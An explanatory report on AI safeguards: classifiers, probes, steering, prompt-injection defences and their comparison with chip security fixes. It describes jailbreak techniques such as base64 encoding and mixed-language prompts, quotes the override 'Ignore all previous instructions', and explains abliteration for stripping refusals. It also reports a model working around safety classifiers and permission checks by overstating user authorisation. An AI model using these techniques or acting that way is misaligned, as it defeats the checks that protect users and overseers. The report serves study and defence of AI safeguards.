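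The five misses matter because people who want harmful information can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator can block accounts that keep trying. One lucky answer is also less useful than a method that works on many questions, so researchers concentrate on jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, and especially on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject.

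### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to defend against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

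The researchers had a language model write example requests and answers for each category. They created more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques, then trained two classifiers on the full set. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list of categories, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the guarded model.

One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate goes above the threshold, the system stops sending text. Users can start reading before the answer is finished, but the system can't take back what they have already read.

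The researchers recruited outside testers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them ten forbidden questions. A tester who found one jailbreak that worked on all ten could earn up to $15,000.

The researchers judged answers against a checklist of relevant details for each question, produced by a version of the model without safety training. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as well as that model's own answers. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of them answered all ten questions to this standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no tester answered more than six, even with all of that tester's reports combined.

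Sharma and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately on a sample of the testers' prompts. With ordinary safety training alone, 14% of these attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Even the model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, because testers had often changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the safeguards.

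Some high-scoring reports seem to have exploited the grading rather than bypassed the classifiers. For example, very long answers could collect points on the checklist for their length alone. One apparently universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a programming error in the software around the classifier, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

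The prototype was too strict to release because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai. The researchers built an improved version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, covering only chemical weapons. They tested it automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added.

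The new version increased refusals on claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The results from the two versions are hard to combine because people spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the improved version faced only automated tests. Human attackers can adapt to what they learn about a system, unlike a fixed set of prompts.

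### A cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with further attacks on the earlier design, which judged requests and answers separately. Attackers had found exchanges in which neither part looked harmful on its own. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% right under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Because the two results differed so much, the researchers worried that attackers could probably find disguises that weakened the model less.

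The first change was to use one classifier that judges the answer together with the request. This made the system harder to defeat but increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half. The next change was to add a first-stage classifier that uses less compute than the main one. It checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the main classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so its threshold can be low.

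In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses the activations that the guarded model has already computed for each token. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. A probe on a Google model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a whole answer.

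If the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the larger classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and with a threshold of 0 the system would let the exchange continue. The combination works better than two separate classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier.

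Cunningham and colleagues had outside testers attack each version with eight forbidden questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows how much computation each version uses relative to the first.

| Version | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
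|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first version added about as much to the cost of running a model as the 2025 system did, the last version would add less than 1%. The last version passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

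The evidence that the last version is also the hardest to defeat is weaker. At the first version's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could partly be luck. No attack got the last version to answer all eight questions at the required level, but testers had spent far less effort on it, an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

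The refusal figures come from Anthropic's own traffic. For the last version, the company ran the system in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The 0.05% rate is one refusal in every 2,000 requests, while the increase measured in 2025 was about one in 260.

Other companies also run a check that needs little computation before one that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage detects whether a conversation is about biology, whereas theirs looks directly for jailbreak attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. That method's first layer quickly rejected most of the image, leaving the heavier computation for the doubtful parts.

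### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's most capable models show how much classifiers can change a product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026, have "identical model weights", according to the system card. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain approved US organisations could use it.

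Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard follows the two-stage design. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user gets an answer instead of a refusal.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to write working attacks on an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. With the safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable 5.1 uses the same weights, but Anthropic did not publish separate results for it because the classifiers fired throughout the cybersecurity tests, making its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers the safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get round, and said it had found no jailbreak of critical severity.

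The classifiers have to separate activities that look alike. Fable 5.1 will search for security holes in source code, which defenders often need to do, but it won't search compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source. Anthropic chose a wide margin, so the classifiers also block people with a legitimate reason to examine a compiled program. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model in this area.

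False alarms were noticeable when Fable 5 came out in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That is much higher than the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, although sessions can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was rerouted to the older model. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer.

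Rerouting can also make a model look worse in ways that are hard to diagnose. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal technology blog, paddo (2026) recalls that users in July thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside test showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. According to paddo, Anthropic's figures show that Fable 5.1 trailed Mythos 5.1 by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity.

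The model itself can also work around a classifier's block. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model started assistants with permission checks off, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Classifiers mainly guard against users with bad intentions, but in these cases the user had not asked for the workaround.

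### Steering

As a model processes a token, it passes a long list of activations from one layer to the next. Call this list h. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a vector of the same length and α is a number that sets the strength of the push. The next layer receives h′ and carries on as usual. Setting α to zero removes the effect completely.

A common way to find v is to collect two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as conversations in which the model refuses a request and conversations in which it complies. The researchers record the activations at one layer for each example, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Any single pair of examples would also differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging over many examples cancels out much of that variation, so the remaining difference should mostly reflect refusal.

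Suppose that a model had only two activations at this layer. Two refusals give (3, 2) and (5, 2), which average (4, 2). Two compliant answers give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The vector is

v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

A new request produces h = (1.5, 2). With α = 0.5, steering gives h′ = (1.5, 2) + (1.5, 0.5) = (3, 2.5). The first number was near the compliant average and is now most of the way to the refusing average, so the model is more likely to refuse. A negative α would have the opposite effect.

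The example also shows why steering can have side effects. If the second activation mainly reflected how formal the text was, then the refusals in the sample happened to be more formal, and adding the vector would make every steered answer slightly more formal too. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, so a vector can include many unintended differences like this.

A large α causes a different problem. With α = 4, the same request would give (13.5, 6), far outside anything in the examples. The later layers learned to handle activations in the usual range, so they may produce repetitive or incoherent text when given such extreme values. A small α may not change the model's behaviour enough, and there may be no setting that changes it reliably without harming the answers.

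Only someone who can run code inside the model can steer it, so a business that rents a model over the internet generally has to rely on prompts. Adding v to every conversation also affects harmless requests, but a probe or another classifier can restrict steering to requests that look harmful. Because the probe reads a direction in the activations and v adds to it, an operator using both at the same layer would have to check that steering had not distorted the probe's scores.

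Anthropic's documented uses of steering are mostly experiments. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes steering Mythos 5 against "grader awareness", the model's internal signs that something is scoring its work. This affected how the model communicated in coding tasks. Experiments like this let researchers check whether good behaviour depends on the model having detected a test, which is hard to tell from its answers. They also show that steering along one direction can change something as broad as how a model communicates.

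### Steering in a released product

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it also described a safeguard that may have brought steering to ordinary users. It was meant to avoid helping other companies develop the most advanced language models. A classifier would detect such work, for example on the design of specialised AI chips. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would then make Fable 5's answers less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model, and users would not be able to tell that the safeguard had been applied. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights that work alongside the original ones.

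Loss of ability is normally an unwanted side effect of steering, but here it was the aim, because Anthropic was concerned about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own.

The plan drew immediate criticism, much of it about the secrecy. Understanding AI quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Academic researchers testing the model might have measured the degraded version without knowing it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argued that training can't guarantee the behaviour users get if the company can alter it while the model runs. Companies should therefore, it argued, take guarantees about the running model as seriously as their published rules for its behaviour.

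Classifiers and system prompts raise the same concern. Users can at least tell that something has intervened when they get a refusal or a notice that another model has taken over, but they may not notice a slightly worse answer because they have nothing to compare it with.

Anthropic gave way on the evening of 10 June and amended the system card the next day. It now visibly sends flagged requests about developing advanced models to an Opus model, as it does with flagged cybersecurity requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the original plan a serious mistake and noted that the company had undone it within 48 hours. Anthropic had listed steering as only one of several possible methods, so it is unclear whether any user received a steered answer during that time.

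## How closely do the layers around a model match those around a chip?

Security researchers often compare attacks on language models with older attacks on computers. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, with a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program so much data that some of it runs as commands. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) also compares individual defences. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, with a processor that runs instructions speculatively.

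The comparisons in the last four rows of the table are this report's own, as are those in the rest of this section except where a source is cited.

| In a computer | Around a model | Who drew the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow and other memory corruption | Prompt injection | Schneier on Security; Williams-King and colleagues |
| Stack canary, a stored value whose change reveals an overflow | Classifier | *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* |
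| NX bit, which stops the processor running data as code | Separate channels for instructions and data inside the model (proposed) | *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* |
| Barrier against speculative execution | Rule that withdraws an agent's tools | Dongol |
| Microcode update | System prompt | Made here |
| Disable bit | Steering, or a withheld feature | Made here |
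| Match register | Classifier | Made here |
| KPTI | Keeping data and permissions out of the model's reach | Made here |

### Where each layer sits

Microcode works below the level of program instructions, so a program that executes a division cannot stop a match register from diverting that instruction. A system prompt, by contrast, is part of the model's input, so the model has to interpret the correction using the same weights that may be at fault.

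Williams-King and colleagues describe this as a missing boundary between the operator's text and the user's. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the system prompt of OpenAI's leading models by writing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI then trained its models to rank instructions by their source, but later jailbreaks still exploited confusion between sources.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* reports a small test in which two open models received a financial company's system prompt with strict rules, followed by five kinds of prompt injection. Both models refused every harmful request, but the injected text often changed the length and framing of their answers. This shows that a user's text influences how a model handles its rules, but not that it can overturn them.

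A classifier can sit outside the flawed model. *Exstill* (2026) describes a guard model that screens both the user's prompts and the main model's replies, on the grounds that safety training is "a tendency, not a guarantee". The guard is also a trained model, so its behavior isn't guaranteed either.

Steering is closer to microcode in position, because it acts partway through the computation. But a chip vendor knows what the routine being replaced is supposed to do, whereas researchers estimate a steering vector from examples and may not know everything it affects.

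Developers can also correct a model by adding a short prefix of learned numbers to its input. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a prefix trained to make a model behave more like a safer one. It adds 0.003% to the number of parameters, or about 210,000 for a model with 7 billion. Developers can join several prefixes to cover several risks and distribute them between major releases, much as Intel distributes microcode. But the prefix works only if the original weights respond to it, and the researchers left open how well it would resist attackers who adapt to it.

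### Match registers and classifiers

A match register and a classifier both detect a condition and change what happens next. Fable 5.1 sends flagged requests to an older model, much as a match register redirects execution to patch RAM.

The register and the classifier differ in how they recognise a match. The register checks whether two addresses are equal, and a program cannot use the faulty routine without reaching its address. A classifier has to estimate what a text means, and an attacker can express the same meaning in many ways. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, academic cryptography or instructions for an attack.

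Williams-King and colleagues give two examples of rewording that got past a model's safety training. ChatGPT's 4o-mini model refused to explain how to cut down a stop sign, but when they encoded the question in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, it gave an answer that was mostly nonsense. GPT-4o refused to explain how to break into a car in both English and Japanese, but listed tools when a Japanese prompt asked for an answer in English. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's safety training may have contained examples in each language but none that mixed the two. A classifier trained on examples could have the same kind of gap.

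A match register triggers at a specific address whether or not the flaw would occur there, so a patch for one faulty division also has to check every correct one. The unnecessary diversions take a little time, but the program still gets the right answer. When a classifier raises a false alarm, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Classifiers also take computing time, so an operator can end up with both extra computation and worse responses.

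A classifier that reads a model's answers can help even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, because the harmful answer still has to pass the classifier. This works only if the classifier recognises the answer as harmful, whereas a chip's match register does not become less reliable when someone tries to deceive it.

### Disable bits, steering and withheld features

Steering is a poor match for a disable bit. Once software sets the bit, the optimisation it controls no longer runs. A steering vector makes some behaviour more or less likely, and its effect depends on how the model's later layers process it. If those layers are part of the problem, the operator has no guarantee that the behaviour will stop.

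Withholding a feature is a much closer match. OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that it "deterministically disables" certain tools that an attacker could use to extract private data. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside sites. It also loses its agent mode and deep research feature, and cannot download files for analysis.

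According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, an injection in an uploaded file can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer. But if the injection tells the model to send the user's data to an attacker's website, the live browsing tool it would need is unavailable. This protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

Like a disable bit, the setting affects only the features its designers connected to it. It does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and an organisation's administrators can leave risky apps enabled. OpenAI therefore does not guarantee that data cannot escape. The setting also removes features for people who would never have been attacked, although those with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

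### KPTI and limits on what a model can reach

KPTI left the faulty load path in place but put the kernel's data out of the program's reach. Rescorla (2026) describes a similar principle for agents in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He writes that current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts this into practice by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's message. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would work roughly like this:

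1. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the address.
3. The software running the program labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before sending the report, the software checks the labels against its security policy.

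An instruction hidden in the message cannot add a step to the program, such as forwarding the rest of the inbox, but it can still change the address. The software can then refuse to send the report, because the attacker is not one of the report's permitted readers.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) suggests that any loss of usefulness will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

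Restricting the agent's general access would be less effective. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, a prompt injection can make it put private data into a plausible message. CaMeL's policy instead depends on which data the agent is sending and to whom.

Dongol studies a simpler rule, in which a monitor withdraws tools from the agent. In his example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, then reads the email, which tells it to fetch a web address containing that number. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent first reads untrusted text, the model can still follow the injected instruction, but the fetch fails.

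He compares this rule, which he calls a fence, with a barrier against speculative execution, but notes a difference. A programmer can put a processor barrier just before the code that would leak. An injection brings its own leaking step, which the model may take at any time after reading it, so the fence must be in place by the first untrusted read. In another example, the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send messages. The injection can make the agent send the secret before that last step.

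Dongol proved that such a fence works no matter how the model chooses what to obey, provided that each injection makes a single call and the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on the secrets. The proof compares the agent with one that runs the same plan under the same monitor but ignores injections, and counts only the additional leaks. It covers agents whose steps a planner fixes in advance, not those in which the model chooses every action. It also doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing.

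The fence is a problem for an agent that must reply to the email, because the agent needs its sending tool. The user could approve replies instead, but this can leak information in a way that resembles a cache attack. Suppose Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send private data instead. The monitor allows the injected message only if the data is identical to the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who can time the messages can therefore learn whether the two match.

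This pairing holds best when the flawed part keeps misbehaving, but the safeguard protects only what the operator can keep outside the model. The operator can keep passwords and email accounts out of reach, but knowledge of how to make a weapon is in the weights and can't be removed from reach the way an operating system unmaps memory. To guard against that kind of harm, the operator still has to rely on training and classifiers, or decide who may use the model.

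### How anyone knows that a fix works

A chip vendor can run a known exploit before and after a fix to see whether it stops working. The result is clear, but it applies only to that exploit. The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026) reports an exploit that got past the defences of an up-to-date system. The attacker's program times a hardware interrupt to arrive after the processor has cleaned its branch predictor and before the kernel uses it, which corrupts the predictor again. The defence against branch target injection worked as intended, but it left the predictor behind the flaw in place.

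Developers usually test an AI safeguard by measuring how often attacks succeed. If a defence stops all of 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 0.3%, because a defence with that failure rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of prompt. Dongol notes that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites work in which attackers who adapted to their targets defeated twelve recent defences.

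His own method replaces the measured rate with a computer-checked proof. The proof can cover every behaviour within its assumptions because the monitor's rule is simple enough to write down exactly. Nobody has a comparable description of what a language model will do with every prompt.

### Narrow patches and finite guardrails

Williams-King and colleagues argue that safety training has become a series of narrow patches. Developers train a model to resist each jailbreak that someone finds, but similar ones still work. The researchers attribute this to developers adding safety after a model has learned everything else, when no amount of further training can cover every input. Attacking also takes less effort than defending, because attackers can easily find new jailbreaks or have another model generate them. The researchers predict that attackers will keep winning until developers use more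 principled designs, such as separating instructions from data or requiring formal proof that an action is safe.

Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. IEEE Security & Privacy, a journal, published the paper in May 2026. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The main proof runs as follows:

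1. Take a prompt that the policy forbids, and the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one with harmless text. The statement is therefore true of some of them.
2. Write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it finds a valid proof of this statement for some prompt, then outputs that prompt.
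3. This program is short, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. The search must therefore fail, so no checker can prove the statement, although it is true of many prompts.

Vassilev's proof does not establish his conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without calculating that length. By his definition, the policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof. A guardrail that refused everything would be useless, but it would be finite and no prompt could get past it. In his second theorem, about prompts of limited length, one of the two cases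 relies on the checker failing to prove a false statement, which is what a good checker should do.

His practical argument is stronger. Language is ambiguous, and no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern model. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks and regularly updating the guardrails, since a prompt that defeated the old rules may fail against the new ones. He told NIST that the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. Williams-King and colleagues disagree with him largely on this point, because they doubt that narrow patches can achieve it.

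The history of memory corruption supports both sides. Williams-King and colleagues point out that memory corruption still accounts for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities after decades of research, and that the lasting remedies are safer programming languages and formal verification. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* agrees that attackers found a way round each defence, but adds that the defences together made exploitation substantially harder, though it gives no figures.

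On AMD's Zen 2 processors, the Retbleed attack read data at 3.9 kilobytes a second in 2022. The 2026 interrupt attack read 5.47 bytes a second, about 700 times slower, on a Zen 2 machine with all the default defences against branch target injection. It still found and read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts.

For AI models, the improved Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1.2 attempts on average without the classifiers and more than 20 with them. However, 20 automated attempts take little effort. The thousands of hours that human testers spent looking for a universal jailbreak are better evidence that finding one takes a lot of effort, at least against the strict prototype they attacked.

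### Who can remove the layer

An administrator who turns off KPTI or the Downfall protection usually wants more speed, and the main risk is to that machine and its users.

With a hosted model, only the operator can remove the system prompt, classifiers or steering. If the weights are openly released, anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and leave out these safeguards, which are separate from the weights. Someone who does this may want the harmful answers, in which case the risk falls on other people.

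Refusals that a model learned in training are part of the weights, but people can remove those too. Researchers found that refusal in several models depends largely on one direction in the activations. The technique known as abliteration finds this direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, much as in steering. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the technique edits the weights so that an activation h becomes

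h − (h·r)r

For example, if h is (3, 2) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). The part that signalled refusal is gone, and the rest is unchanged. This needs no retraining. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* reports successes on Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models, but notes that much of the evidence comes from community blog posts.

A chip's owner has less power over its permanent parts. Owners can decline an update, but normally only the vendor can write new microcode that the processor will accept. EntrySign was serious because it let others do so.

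A developer can retrain a model and replace its weights, but the only remedy for a chip flaw that can't be patched is to "throw our devices away and buy new ones", as Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* puts it. Replacing weights works best on the developer's own servers, because people who have downloaded an older open model can keep using it. Rescorla noted in July 2026 that the most capable models were all closed, but that open ones were already good enough for many kinds of misuse. He concluded that policy would have to deal with the effects of that misuse because preventing it was not practical.
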